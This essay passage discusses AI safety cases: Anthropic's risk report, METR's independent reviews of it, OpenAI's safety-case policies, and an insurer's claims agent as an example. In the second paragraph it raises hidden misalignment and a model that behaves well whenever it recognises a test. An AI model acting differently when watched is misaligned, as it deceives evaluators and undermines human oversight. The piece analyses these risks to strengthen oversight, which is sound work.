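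The reason for the agreement determines how long the conclusion will hold. Capabilities grow with each model, so an argument that depends on their limits weakens even if the safeguards stay the same. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly with scale. The insurer could be in a similar position. If outsiders accept its system mainly because the agent handles only small claims, their approval is weak evidence of what would happen with large ones.

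In the report, Anthropic supports the claim that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four sub-claims, each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could distort several of them at once, and Anthropic lists as another limitation that it may have underestimated the model's awareness of being tested.

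Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

METR had already reached a similar verdict on a different risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own evaluations. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. One of the faults it found was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

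A reviewer can also accept the top claim but dispute whether the system has reached a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An insurer that sets a warning level for wrong refusals should therefore also decide who determines whether the system has reached it, and what happens next.

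### Whether the case becomes paperwork

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

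Critics can object that such documents easily become a formality. A team that has already decided to launch will look for evidence in favour, and few people will closely read a document as long as Anthropic's August report, which is 186 pages. LLMs make the problem worse because they can produce a plausible case in minutes. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes several projects that used LLMs to generate assurance cases, but found no existing approach that used them to review one. Writing a case may therefore become much faster while checking it remains slow.

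The best reply is that an explicit argument is easier to challenge than a general assurance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that setting out the argument helps developers and third parties spot shortcomings in a risk assessment. METR's reviews support this. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had presented the survey as evidence. It could also separate the argument about capabilities from the argument about safeguards because Anthropic had stated both.

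This reply works only if somebody outside the team that built the agent reads the case and can delay the launch. The insurer can make this more likely by publishing the failed tests along with the successful ones, and by giving the decision to someone who doesn't answer to that team. If several versions of the agent have been tested and no result has ever delayed a launch, the insurer should suspect that the tests are too easy or that nobody acts on the results.
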